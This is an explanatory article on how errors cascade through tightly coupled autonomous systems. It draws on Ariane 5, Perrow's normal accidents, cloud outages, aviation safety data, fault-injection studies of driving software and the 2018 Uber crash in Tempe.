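# Limiting error cascades in tightly coupled autonomous systems

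## Errors, coupling and cascades: what the terms mean

In an error cascade, the failure of one part of a system causes other parts to fail. The best-known cascades happen in power grids, where the loss of a few lines can black out a region, but they also happen in software services, in financial markets, between vehicles on a road and among AI agents. (An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, acts through tools and observes the result.) Cascades are a particular worry in autonomous systems because one machine can act on another's mistake before any person has seen it.

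The vocabulary comes mainly from computer engineering and sociology. Computer engineers have worked out how a defect in one component leads to a breakdown in another. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow began studying which properties of some systems let small breakdowns combine and spread.

### Faults, errors and failures

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines fault, error and failure separately, though they are near-synonyms in ordinary speech. A system's *service* is what it delivers to its users, whether those are people or other machines. A *failure* occurs when the service stops being correct. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the cause of an error, or what investigators judge to be the cause.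 Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them.

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 shows how a fault can lead to an error and then a failure. Lions (1996) chaired the inquiry board and reported its findings in *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*. The rocket carried an inertial reference unit, a set of gyroscopes and accelerometers with its own computer, which worked out how the rocket was moving and which way it was pointing. Engineers had reused the unit's software from Ariane 4 almost unchanged. The fault was an instruction that converted a 64-bit number into a 16-bit format, which can hold nothing larger than 32,767, with no protection against a number too big to fit. This did no harm on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up considerably more horizontal speed early in its flight. The number became too large for the format and the conversion broke down, which was the error.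 The unit then shut down its processor, as the specification required after any such exception, and the rest of the rocket stopped receiving correct data, which was the failure. The calculation that included the conversion served to align the unit on the launch pad and had no use after lift-off.

So far only one component had failed. Avižienis and colleagues describe how failure spreads from one component to another. Inside a component, one error turns into another as the computation goes on. When an error reaches the service the component delivers, the component fails. Its failure is then a fault for whatever receives the service, and the chain starts over there. On Ariane 5 the receiver was the on-board computer, which steered the engine nozzles. It processed a diagnostic pattern from the reference unit as flight data and swung the nozzles to their limit. The rocket veered until it met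 the air at an angle of more than 20 degrees, the boosters separated from the main stage, and their separation triggered the self-destruct system. The break-up began a little over two seconds after the reference unit failed.

Many errors never cause a failure. A program may overwrite a bad value before using it, or may never need it. A spare part may cover for a broken one, sometimes without anyone having planned it, because it is hard to build a system with no redundancy at all. The number of errors in a system is therefore a poor guide to the number of failures. Whether an error causes a failure also depends on how much the parts rely on each other. Avižienis and colleagues say that the dependence of part A on part B can range from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none. They define trust as dependence that somebody has accepted, perhaps without thinking about it. Ariane's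 designers seem to have trusted the reference units in this sense, because they gave the on-board computer no way to handle a unit that sent diagnostics instead of measurements.

Testing and review remove many faults before a system goes into use. Ariane's engineers looked for this one and found seven variables that could cause such an exception. They protected four and left three alone, partly to keep the unit's workload under 80 percent and partly because they reasoned that those three could not grow too large. They were wrong about one of the three. A *residual error* is an error that remains after sensing, processing and testing. According to Avižienis and colleagues, most of the development faults that remain in large software are elusive, meaning that only a rare combination of internal conditions and outside requests activates them. Engineers have great trouble reproducing that combination.

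### Perrow's two dimensions

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that people manage to stop the chain from fault to failure in some systems and not in others because systems differ in how their parts interact and how tightly those parts are coupled. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* sets out his criteria briefly.

Interactions can be linear or complex. In a linear system, problems spread along a sequence that operators know and can follow. On an assembly line, for example, a failure in the middle will not combine in a surprising way with a failure near the end. *Interactive complexity* means that some interactions were not planned by designers and cannot readily be seen by operators. It tends to occur where parts are close together or share a connection, where there are feedback loops, and where instruments give only indirect information. A chemical plant, for example,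 may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier or later one, so a problem can appear far from its origin.

Coupling can be loose or tight. In *tight coupling*, the connected parts have little spare time, stock or choice, so a change in one quickly forces a change in another. Perrow's criteria distinguish the two as follows.

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Processing cannot wait | Delays are possible |
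| Order | The sequence of steps never varies | People can change the sequence |
| Method | Only one way to reach the goal | Other ways exist |
| Supplies, equipment and staff | Little slack | Slack is possible |
| Buffers and backups | Only those that designers built in | Others turn up by good luck |
| Substitutes | Few, and only planned ones | People can find them as needed |

*Slack* means spare time, distance, stock or capacity that absorbs a disturbance. The bottom two rows of the table matter in practice because operators of a loosely coupled system can improvise, while those of a tightly coupled one have only the protections planned in advance. AHRQ PSNet's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book for health workers, emphasises that a tightly coupled process, once started, must finish within a certain period. By that test, hospitals are tightly coupled and other health care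 organisations are not.

Perrow gives examples of all four combinations. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, because its failures have no odd side effects and the work can usually wait. A dam is linear but tightly coupled. Engineers can understand what has broken, but they cannot isolate it, and other parts fail too. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Unexpected interactions happen all the time, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher, and a dean can delay or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear power plant is complex and tightly coupled.

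Perrow thought the dangerous systems were those that are both complex and tightly coupled, because they are vulnerable to what he called a *system accident*, in which two or more failures, perhaps quite small, interact in a way that designers, procedures and training did not anticipate. The interaction defeats the safeguards and confuses the operators, and tight coupling spreads the damage before they can work out what is happening. The accident at Three Mile Island involved four failures, three of which had happened before. The fourth was in a newly installed safety device. Staff would easily have handled any one of them alone, but together they produced readings that were correct and yet misleading. The operators followed their training, which made matters worse, and over half of the reactor core melted.

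Perrow's definition of a system accident is narrow. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents*, another summary of his book, reduces the test to whether the designers had anticipated the interaction between the failures. If they had, it was a component failure accident, which is far more common. Perrow did not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the Challenger space shuttle as system accidents, because he thought large and avoidable mistakes explained them. Other writers apply his theory more freely. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) says that Chernobyl unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow also held that system accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems, but Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) dispute this in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*.

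Coupling probably matters more than interactive complexity for cascades. A dam has very little interactive complexity, yet its failures still spread. Complexity makes things worse mainly by keeping people from understanding a failure in time to respond. Dulac and colleagues argue that tight coupling itself leads to interactive complexity, which seems plausible for a large network but wrong for a dam.

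How tightly coupled a system is also depends on where one draws its boundary. Many computers failed when the year 2000 arrived, but the failures stayed isolated, and Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many people had thought. Systems that were tightly coupled internally were only loosely coupled to each other. Coupling can also change over time. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once separation rules and narrow routes were feasible, while AI seems to be becoming more tightly coupled. In 2023 Bianchi and colleagues regarded AI as complex but not yet tightly coupled, since few systems fed one model's output into another. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues) described agents that interact across business units and organisations, some of them with unknown counterparties on the open internet.

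### Cascades and common-cause failures

Several parts of a system can fail at nearly the same time without a cascade. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the vocabulary for an international safety standard on car electronics, distinguishes a cascading failure, in which one element's failure causes another to fail, from a *common-cause failure*, in which two or more elements fail as the direct result of a single event or root cause.

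A blackout is the usual example of a cascade. When a power line goes out of service, its load shifts to other lines and may overload some of them. In *Analysis of Cascading Infrastructure Failures*, Dobson characterizes a cascade by this progressive weakening, in which each failure makes further failures more likely. The blackout can then disrupt transport, communications and water supply.

The ISO vocabulary illustrates a common cause with a system that compares two temperature sensors and treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault. If something makes both sensors wrong in the same way, the difference stays below 5 °C and the check detects no fault. Avižienis and colleagues say more generally that faults with a common cause usually produce similar errors, which the system's detection mechanisms cannot tell apart.

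Ariane 5 suffered both kinds of failure. It carried a second reference unit as a running backup, with identical hardware and software. The European Space Agency's press notice *Ariane 501* (1996) described a "simultaneous failure" of the two units, but the backup stopped first, in the preceding 72-millisecond data cycle. Both units failed because the same value became too large for the same number format. Neither affected the other, though the timing alone might have suggested a cascade between them. The cascade ran from the main unit to the on-board computer and then to the nozzles.

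The two kinds of failure need different remedies. According to *Safety barriers against common cause failure and cascading failure*, a literature review, barriers against common-cause failures have to remove whatever acts on several components at once, while barriers against cascades have to block or weaken the path from one component to the next. On Ariane 5, a partition between the two reference units would not have helped, because nothing passed between them. A backup with differently written software might have survived, but it would not have closed the path from a failed unit to the on-board computer. Closing that path required a check on the incoming data, and even a perfect check would probably not have saved the rocket, because with both units down the computer had no good data to switch to. Lions traced the design to a habit of guarding only against random hardware failures, for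 which an identical backup is a sensible remedy.

Using AI models from different suppliers does not make their errors independent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews research that found that language models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a similar result for programming. Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 problems to twelve models and found that programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent programs. The models in that experiment did not pass errors to one another, so blocking the paths between them would not have helped.

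### Autonomy and the central claim

A system is autonomous, in the sense relevant to cascades, if it acts on its own readings without waiting for approval, whether or not it is intelligent. Ariane's on-board computer qualifies, and Reid and colleagues point out that self-driving cars and rule-based automation run in loops of planning, acting and observing, just as language-model agents do. They treat autonomy as a matter of degree, which designers can adjust by adding checkpoints where an agent must get approval before continuing. Bianchi and colleagues similarly recommend reducing coupling in a car that takes instructions through a language model by putting a confirmation screen between the model and the controls. Autonomy and tight coupling tend to occur together because removing an approval step also removes the delay it caused.

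Better sensing and processing make errors rarer, but they also encourage people to run systems faster, connect them more closely and drop their backups. Each remaining error can then have a larger *consequence*, meaning the whole loss that follows from it, including the failures it sets off. This is the central claim about error cascades in autonomous systems. Bellotti (2021) makes a version of it in *Helping Humans and Computers Fight Together*, drawing on her experience as a software engineer to argue that automation may make failures less common but "far more serious when they occur."

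Designers who take the claim seriously can try to reduce errors or shorten cascades. The Ariane inquiry found a missed opportunity to do each. A ground test that fed the reference unit simulated signals from the new trajectory would have exposed the fault before launch. If the unit had kept supplying its best estimate of the rocket's attitude instead of shutting down, the error might never have reached the nozzles.

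## Why rarer errors can do more damage

The claim that rarer errors can cost more in total is easiest to check as a multiplication. The expected loss over a year is the number of errors in a typical year times what each one costs on average:

expected loss = error rate × consequence per error

Suppose a system makes 100 errors a year and each does 1 unit of damage, for a yearly total of 100 units. Engineers improve the sensors and software until the system makes only 10 errors a year. The owners then run it faster and connect it to more of their other equipment, so each error now does 30 units of damage. The yearly total rises to 300 units, three times the original, even though the system makes 90 percent fewer errors.

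When errors become rarer, the loss rises only if the consequence per error grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the example, errors fell tenfold, so a consequence of 10 per error would have left the loss unchanged. If engineers halve the errors, the consequence has to more than double for the loss to rise, and if they remove 99 percent, it has to grow more than a hundredfold. Showing that the remaining errors are bigger therefore doesn't prove that the loss has risen.

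A single number, *e*, can also express the condition. If a tenfold cut in errors multiplies the consequence per error by 10 to the power *e*, the loss falls when *e* is below 1, stays the same when it equals 1, and rises when it is above 1. In the example, *e* is about 1.5.

Error rate here means errors per year, not per operation. If a sorting robot makes a tenth as many errors per package but its owner sends ten times as many packages through it, the yearly number of errors stays the same. The extra packages have value, so a higher loss does not prove that the owner chose badly.

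Rare, large errors also make the loss harder to measure. If errors occur independently, the yearly loss in the original system is typically within about 10 units of its average of 100. In the improved system, it typically differs from its average of 300 by about 95 units, so a single year's total is weak evidence of the average loss.

Nothing in the formula links the two factors. The argument needs some reason why cutting errors would raise the cost of those that remain.

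### Spending reliability on speed and scale

Bellotti starts with server administration, where people used to configure servers by hand and mistyped commands or forgot machines. Software companies then built programs that read the instructions from a text file and reconfigured the servers automatically. Mistakes became rarer, which allowed the systems to become faster and more complex, but the remaining errors could now spread through many subsystems almost at once. Bellotti mentions a bug that disabled a large part of the internet for several hours in November 2020, and says that error-reducing technology behaves unexpectedly and causes catastrophic outages a few times a year at the top technology firms.

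She also describes Amazon's warehouses, where robots were meant to improve both safety and efficiency. Some of the robotised warehouses had injury rates five times the industry average. Fewer workers had accidents while moving goods, but more suffered from repetitive strain and exhaustion because they stood at their stations and kept up with the machines. This supports only half of the argument, because Amazon did turn the improvement into speed, but the new injuries came from the ordinary pace of work and not from rare errors that had become more harmful. Bellotti doesn't give the total loss before and after in either case, so neither is evidence that a company passed the break-even point.

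Google deliberately trades reliability for speed. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its services, explains the *error budget*. Managers set a target, for example that 99.999 percent of requests in a quarter must succeed, and the remaining 0.001 percent is the budget. A problem that makes 0.0002 percent of requests fail uses up a fifth of it. Developers may release new features while some budget remains. If they exhaust it, releases stop for a time and engineers work to make the service more robust. Google treats the target as a maximum as well as a minimum, because much higher reliability would mean missing chances to add features or cut costs.

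So at least one large company does use its spare reliability to make changes faster, but the error budget also limits how much it can use. Engineers count failed requests rather than faults, so one error that breaks a great deal uses as much of the budget as many small ones. The budget in effect caps error rate times consequence within the service, but it leaves out losses in other systems that depend on the service.

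Ships had no such cap when they acquired radar. A careful captain without radar slows down in fog. *Human Factors and the Collision Problem* (1969) reported that collisions per fog day had risen about thirtyfold in the fifteen years since radar came into use, and cited this as evidence that many mariners were relying on radar to avoid collisions instead of slowing down. In 1956, for example, the liners *Andrea Doria* and *Stockholm* met nearly head-on in fog off Nantucket, at relatively high speed. WorkBoat's *Learning from experience part III* calls this "a classic radar-assisted collision". Radar presumably made crews less likely to miss another ship altogether. But at full speed a crew that misread the screen had less time to correct the mistake, so each remaining error was more likely to end in a collision.

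Perrow collected many cases in which two ships that would have passed safely turned into each other. These cases made up most of the ship-to-ship collisions he studied, according to Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents*. In the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, he argued that the mariners usually had reasonable explanations. Small failures had given each of them a wrong picture of what the other ship was doing.

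The statistics on radar are weaker evidence than the anecdotes. Phillips (1975), in *The Avoidance of Accidents at Sea*, noted 60 collisions in the English Channel area in the eight years to May 1963 and 94 in the next eight. He thought radar had encouraged mariners to take greater risks than the equipment allowed, though he accepted that over-confidence might not be the only cause. These counts are not adjusted for traffic. The number of possible encounters between ships grows roughly with the square of the number of ships, so a 25 percent rise in traffic could account for the whole increase. Traffic is a much less likely explanation for the thirtyfold rise per fog day, since it would have to have grown more than fivefold.

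People who feel better protected may take more risks, which psychologists and economists call *risk compensation*. The economist Sam Peltzman made the idea famous in 1975 by arguing that American drivers had offset the benefit of compulsory safety equipment by driving more dangerously. Critics replied that drivers offset only part of the benefit, if any. They disagreed about the size of *e*, which equals 1 under full compensation and is below 1 under partial compensation, when the safety device still reduces the loss. The radar story requires *e* to be above 1, a stronger claim than most versions of risk compensation make. Someone who knowingly traded safety for speed would presumably stop at the old level of risk. To go beyond that level, people have to overestimate the device, be under pressure from someone else, or leave others to bear part of the loss.

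Commercial pressure can use up a safety margin. In 1967 the captain of the tanker *Torrey Canyon* took a shortcut through the Scilly Islands to save about six hours, because missing high water at the ship's Welsh port would mean a five-day wait. The ship was at full speed when fishing boats delayed his last turn. When he ordered the turn, the ship did not respond because the helm was still on automatic. It spilled 100,000 tons of oil. Perrow used the wreck to show how production pressure reduces slack and pushes a system towards tight coupling. No new safety device led the captain to take the shortcut, but better sensors could also reduce slack by allowing shorter gaps between automated vehicles.

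### Trusted parts lose their backups

A part that almost never fails can do more damage when it does, because there seems to be little reason to prepare for its failure. Bellotti gives the example of computer clocks, which fail only once or twice a decade, so programmers write no backups or checks for them. But a bug can appear in the GPS system that a clock uses as its reference, or the count can become too large for the memory set aside for it, much as a velocity value became too large for its format on Ariane 5. Every program that relies on a correct clock is then exposed, and Bellotti says the damage can reach power grids, medical equipment and bank accounts. Human operators are also a kind of backup, and they lose skill when machines do the routine work.

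Perrow noticed similar neglect in loosely coupled systems. Their designers leave out even quite obvious safety devices because they expect that someone will find a way round a failure. This suggests that people neglect safeguards when they feel safe, and that high reliability is only one reason they feel that way.

The best-documented case is Chubby, a Google service that lets programs on many machines agree which of them holds a lock, the right to act on a shared resource. Google spread copies of the global version across different regions, and it rarely went down. Google's *Service Level Objectives* reports that teams running other services began to depend on Chubby as if it could never fail. When the global version did fail, their services failed too, and many of these outages were visible to users. Chubby had met its availability target, but the other teams relied on the higher availability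 they saw in practice.

Google's engineers responded by scheduling a Chubby outage in any quarter when no genuine failure has pushed availability below the target. Any team that has recently made its service depend on Chubby without a fallback then discovers the problem fairly soon, under conditions the engineers control. The chapter's general advice to operators is "Don't overachieve", and it also suggests slowing some requests so that users don't get used to better performance than promised.

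A planned outage slightly raises the error rate to reduce the damage each real outage does. It is worthwhile if the planned outages do less harm each year than they prevent. Google has not published figures for either, so the case shows that the mechanism is real but not how much harm the planned outages prevented. It also shows that planned outages can reduce trust in a part without making the part permanently worse. The method would be hard to copy where a deliberate failure could injure someone, or where nobody could quickly restore the service.

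### One good component for everyone

A very reliable component attracts users until many organisations depend on it, and when it fails, they all lose service together. The Amazon Web Services outage of late 2025 began with a defect in the system that managed network addresses for one of its databases, and it affected thousands of enterprises, according to *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026). The report also lists Microsoft Azure and Cloudflare outages in the same year, both caused by configuration or software errors.

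Sharing a component does not by itself raise the expected loss. If a hundred companies each run their own servers, and each loses 1 unit a year to a single outage, together they lose 100 units a year. If they all move to one provider that fails once every two years, each outage is a hundred times worse, with a loss of 100 units, but their average loss falls to 50 units a year.

The move would raise the loss only if an outage that hits all hundred companies at once cost more than twice as much as a hundred separate ones. This could happen because customers cannot switch to a competitor that is also down, and a company's emergency plan may rely on the same provider. Recovery may also take longer when everyone restarts at once. Using several suppliers helps only if their failures are independent, which is doubtful for AI models that tend to make the same mistakes.

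Shared dependence therefore concentrates losses into fewer, larger events, but it increases total losses only if simultaneous failures do more damage than the same failures would separately. Donnellan and colleagues attribute the rising cost of outages mainly to the growing number of services and businesses that depend on a single data centre or a single cluster of them. They cite inflation, higher labour and hardware costs, contractual penalties and longer recovery as smaller causes.

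### When only the mix has changed

The average damage per error can also rise without any error becoming more harmful. Suppose a system has 100 errors a year, of which 90 cause 1 unit of damage each and 10 cause 20 units each. The total is 290 units and the average is 2.9. If engineers then remove 80 of the small errors, the total falls to 210 but the average rises to 10.5, because half of the remaining 20 errors are large.

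| | Small errors (cost 1) | Large errors (cost 20) | Total loss | Average per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 290 | 2.9 |
| After | 10 | 10 | 210 | 10.5 |

This probably happens often, because frequent, simple errors are the easiest to find and fix. Someone who looked only at the average damage per error, or at the share of failures that were serious, would conclude that the improvements had backfired. Analysts can avoid this mistake by tracking errors of the same kind over time to see whether each has become more damaging, or by counting errors above some fixed size. In the example, there are 10 large errors both before and after the improvements. If making errors rarer had made them more damaging, either the number of large errors or the damage they did would have increased.

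In a 2024 survey by Uptime, the research firm that employs Donnellan and colleagues, 53 percent of data-centre operators reported an outage with some impact in the previous three years, and 9 percent of the incidents were serious or severe. In 2025 the figures were 50 and 10 percent. Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all operators that had a serious or severe outage, which was about 5 percent in both surveys. The larger share of serious outages in 2025 is therefore not evidence that outages had become more harmful, because a drop in minor ones would produce the same figures.

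### Outages and air accidents

Over a longer period, data-centre outages have become less frequent. The share of operators that had an impactful outage in the previous three years fell from 74 percent in 2020 to 50 percent in 2025, a drop of about a third. If that share is a fair measure of frequency, the average cost per outage would have to have risen by about half since 2020 for the total cost to stay the same.

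The cost figures cover too short a period to settle this. Donnellan and colleagues report that 57 percent of respondents put the cost of their latest major outage above $100,000 in 2025, compared with 54 percent in 2024. The share above $1 million stayed at 20 percent. Fewer than 100 people answered the question each year, so the three-point difference could easily be chance, and inflation alone pushes some outages over a fixed dollar threshold. Earlier reports don't point to steadily worsening outages either. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2025* (2025) described a fourth consecutive year in which both frequency and reported severity declined.

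Some evidence points the other way. Among outages that reached the news, the share lasting more than 48 hours rose for a second year in 2025, partly because undersea and other cables take a long time to repair. The combined share of serious and severe outages rose from 31 to 34 percent. But Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of publicly reported data as poor, and broken cables have little to do with better software. Overall, the data are consistent with a real rise in the cost of each outage, but they do not show that the rise has been large enough to increase the total loss at a typical site. The frequency figures are relative to the industry's growth, so losses across the industry could still have risen.

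Commercial aviation is the main counterexample. Over several decades, flying has become busier and more automated, while accidents and deaths per flight have both fallen. The *Executive Summary* of the 2025 safety report from IATA, the airlines' trade association, describes long-term improvement in accident rates and an extremely low risk of death. The trend is less consistent in the most recent years, as figures from IATA (2026) show. The bottom row gives deaths per accident.

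| | 2024 | 2025 | Average, 2021–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | 54 | 51 | 44 |
| Accidents per million flights | 1.42 | 1.32 | 1.27 |
| Fatal accidents | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Deaths on board | 244 | 394 | 198 |
| Deaths per accident | 4.5 | 7.7 | 4.5 |

Aviation accidents became rarer between 2024 and 2025, but deaths rose by 61 percent. ICAO's *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge*, from the United Nations aviation agency, describes the same combination. This appears to fit the argument, but there are so few fatal accidents a year that the loss of one full aircraft can reverse the trend in deaths. According to TTR Weekly's *IATA releases 2025 Safety Report* (2026), 241 people died on Air India flight 171 and 64 on a PSA Airlines flight, together over 77 percent of the deaths on board. Without those two crashes, the total would have been 89,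 less than half the five-year average.

IATA also says that aviation risk is increasingly concentrated in rare but severe events. This could again be a change in the mix of accidents, since unusual accidents make up more of the total once airlines prevent most ordinary ones. It would be worrying only if severe events were becoming more common or more deadly over many years.

Aviation seems to differ from cloud services in several ways. Probably the most important is that an air accident has limited reach. A crash rarely destroys more than one aircraft, or two in a collision, so adding flights creates more chances of a crash without making each crash larger. A cloud outage, by contrast, affects more customers as the service grows. Air traffic control is also loosely coupled, which Dulac and colleagues describe as deliberate. Controllers keep aircraft well apart, divide the sky into sectors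 that hardly interact, and limit what passes between those sectors.

It also matters who can decide to use up the safety margin. Each ship's captain could respond to radar by sailing faster, while a pilot cannot decide alone to fly closer to the aircraft ahead because the instruments have improved. Perrow compared the two industries and, according to Encyclopedia.com, attributed the higher accident rate at sea to weaker regulation, pressure to meet schedules, poorer communication between captain and crew, and the lower social status of the people travelling. He thought ships could have adopted much of aviation's safety technology, including traffic control, but had not.

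The aviation industry also learns from small errors before they cause large losses. In 1974 a TWA flight crashed into a Virginia mountain after its crew misunderstood a confusing map and the controllers' reports. United Airlines had already warned its own pilots about the same hazard through an internal reporting scheme, but the warning had not reached TWA. A national scheme followed in 1975. It gave near-immunity to people who filed reports and, by Perrow's account, received over 4,000 reports a year. Cloud customers often know less about the systems they depend on. Donnellan and colleagues found that only 39 percent of the operators they asked include systemic risk from third parties in their risk assessments, so most of them have probably never estimated how much damage a failure at a shared supplier would do.

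## How an error travels through a vehicle and down a line of vehicles

A self-driving car runs a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before, much as Ariane 5's on-board computer worked on data from the reference unit. *Perception* programs turn readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. *Tracking* programs link each object to its earlier positions and estimate how it is moving, while *localisation* programs work out where the car itself is. *Planning* programs predict where everything will go and choose a path. *Control* programs convert the path into commands for the actuators, which work the steering, throttle and brakes. Carruth, Goodin and colleagues noted in *Predicting Error Propagation in Autonomous Ground Vehicle Subsystems* (2020) that a few researchers had studied errors in single stages, but hardly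 anyone had followed them through the whole chain.

### One wrong reading

A faulty lidar reading that puts a parked van two metres too close for a single frame, or a tenth of a second, will often do no harm. The perception program may average the bad point with hundreds of good ones from the same van. The tracker blends the new position with older ones, so its estimate moves by only a fraction of the two metres. A correct reading arrives in the next frame, and even if the car has begun to brake, it has barely changed speed. Engineers call it *error masking* when a later step removes an error before it affects the output.

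The same steps can also make an error grow. A tracker that calculates speed from successive positions would turn a two-metre jump in a tenth of a second into a speed of 20 metres per second. If it treats the van as a new object instead, it loses the van's history and has no speed estimate until more frames arrive.

How long an error lasts matters as much as its size. A car can estimate its own position by repeatedly adding the distance it has just covered. If its speed reading is wrong by 1 metre per second for one frame of 0.1 seconds, the position is off by 10 centimetres. If the reading stays wrong for a minute, the position is off by 60 metres, unless another sensor corrects it.

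### Injecting errors into driving software

In *BRAUM* (2022), Gan, Whatmough and colleagues used *fault injection*, the deliberate insertion of errors, to measure how often errors die out. They ran Autoware, a widely used open-source driving system, in a simulator and injected 14,196 errors into 23 of its component programs over 30 days. Some errors imitated random hardware faults by flipping a single bit in the processor. Others imitated attacks, for example by changing an object's label, deleting the object, or moving the car's estimated position by 5 to 300 metres. A third group imitated software bugs by adding a random amount to a program's output.

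No error in the programs that clean up sensor data or detect and track objects changed the commands to the actuators. In localisation, between 0 and 23 percent of errors did, depending on the program. In planning and control, the range was 0 to 100 percent. Errors near the end of the chain were especially likely to change the commands, including 69 percent of those in the filter that smooths the commands and 81 percent of those in the gate that passes them on.

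Early errors died out for several reasons. Lidar produces so many points that corrupting up to 80 out of a thousand or more made no difference. The software also drops any object seen by the cameras that doesn't match one seen by lidar. It then adds the raw lidar points to the planner's map, so an obstacle appears there even if the detection programs missed it. Some errors affected signals that the car did not need at that moment. The smoothing filter was less effective, because it removed some of the small errors but none of the large ones. Nothing after the final gate could mask an error.

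The zero for perception is easy to overinterpret, because the cross-check could miss a common-cause failure that misled both sensors in the same way. Gan and colleagues also counted an output as corrupted only if it fell far outside its normal range, so they treated smaller deviations as masked. The percentages describe how far errors travel rather than how often they would cause a crash, since a car given a wrong command in one frame will usually correct its course in the next few.

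### What protection costs

Some programs mask errors and others don't, so protecting them all equally is wasteful. Gan and colleagues built a system that looks for abnormal outputs and reruns the program that produced them, except where a later step would mask the error. At the final gate, this cut the share of errors reaching the actuators from 81 to 8 percent. The protection made the gate program take 50 percent longer, but that program normally takes less than 0.6 milliseconds. Selective protection used 55 percent less running time than applying the same checks throughout.

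In *VAP*, Wan, Gan and colleagues (2024) compared several kinds of protection on Autoware, this time injecting only bit flips. Their selective scheme checks perception and localisation for abnormal values. It runs planning and control on duplicate hardware and saves messages so that they can restart.

| Protection | Errors reaching the output | Delay from sensing to action | Extra computing energy |
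|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 164 ms | – |
| Checks for abnormal values | 24.2% | 245 ms | 33% |
| Running every program twice | 11.7% | 347 ms | 75% |
| Three copies of the computer | 0% | 164 ms | 170% |
| Saving and restoring the computer's state | 0% | 610 ms | 92% |
| Selective protection | 0% | 173 ms | 4% |

Selective protection adds little computation because the vulnerable programs are also the short ones. Perception and localisation take 127 of the 164 milliseconds but mask most of their own errors, so the designers only have to duplicate the short programs that run last.

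The delay column matters because a scheme that stops every injected error could still make a car more dangerous if it leaves the car less time to react. At 5.6 metres per second, the unprotected car could avoid an obstacle that it detected 5 metres away. With selective protection it needed 5.05 metres, and with saving and restoring it needed 7.56. At a motorway speed of 30 metres per second, the extra 446 milliseconds for saving and restoring would amount to 13 metres.

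The zeros in the table apply only to random hardware faults, because identical copies of a program share its bugs, as they did on Ariane 5.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted for self-driving tests struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The car reported no sensor failure. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

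| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown | Alternates between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
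| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and earlier positions, but it ignored the earlier positions whenever it changed the object's type. It treated unknown objects as stationary and generally predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. It made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Her successive positions would have shown that she was walking into the car's path, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her.

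This helps explain why a perception error could be fatal here but had no effect in the Autoware experiment. Autoware masked such errors by checking where objects were. In Tempe the software had located the woman but lost track of her movement, and no other part of the system supplied that information. New frames normally correct an error, but here they led the software to reclassify her and lose track of her movement again. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car could have stopped in time within the software's own braking limits if it had started braking a little over two seconds before impact, and it had detected her more than three seconds before that point.

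The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently when it didn't need to. During the delay, the software was meant to verify the hazard while the human operator took over, but it gave her no alert. She was looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone. After the delay, the software still did not brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would prevent the collision altogether. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

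Two other backups were missing. Uber had switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during self-driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the crash, Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one.

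Uber then changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, removed the one-second pause and left Volvo's emergency braking on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company ran the crash data through the new version and found that it would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. That is encouraging, but Uber did the test itself, and the new version included other changes, so the result doesn't show how much keeping the history helped. The company also said removing the pause had not increased false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

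### Two barriers inside the machine

An *interruption point* is a place where a barrier can stop an error or delay it until it is checked. One common barrier compares each new reading with a prediction based on earlier ones and rejects the reading if the two differ too much. Designers usually set the limit in standard deviations, a measure of how much normal readings vary. Gan and colleagues used the average of the last ten frames as the prediction.

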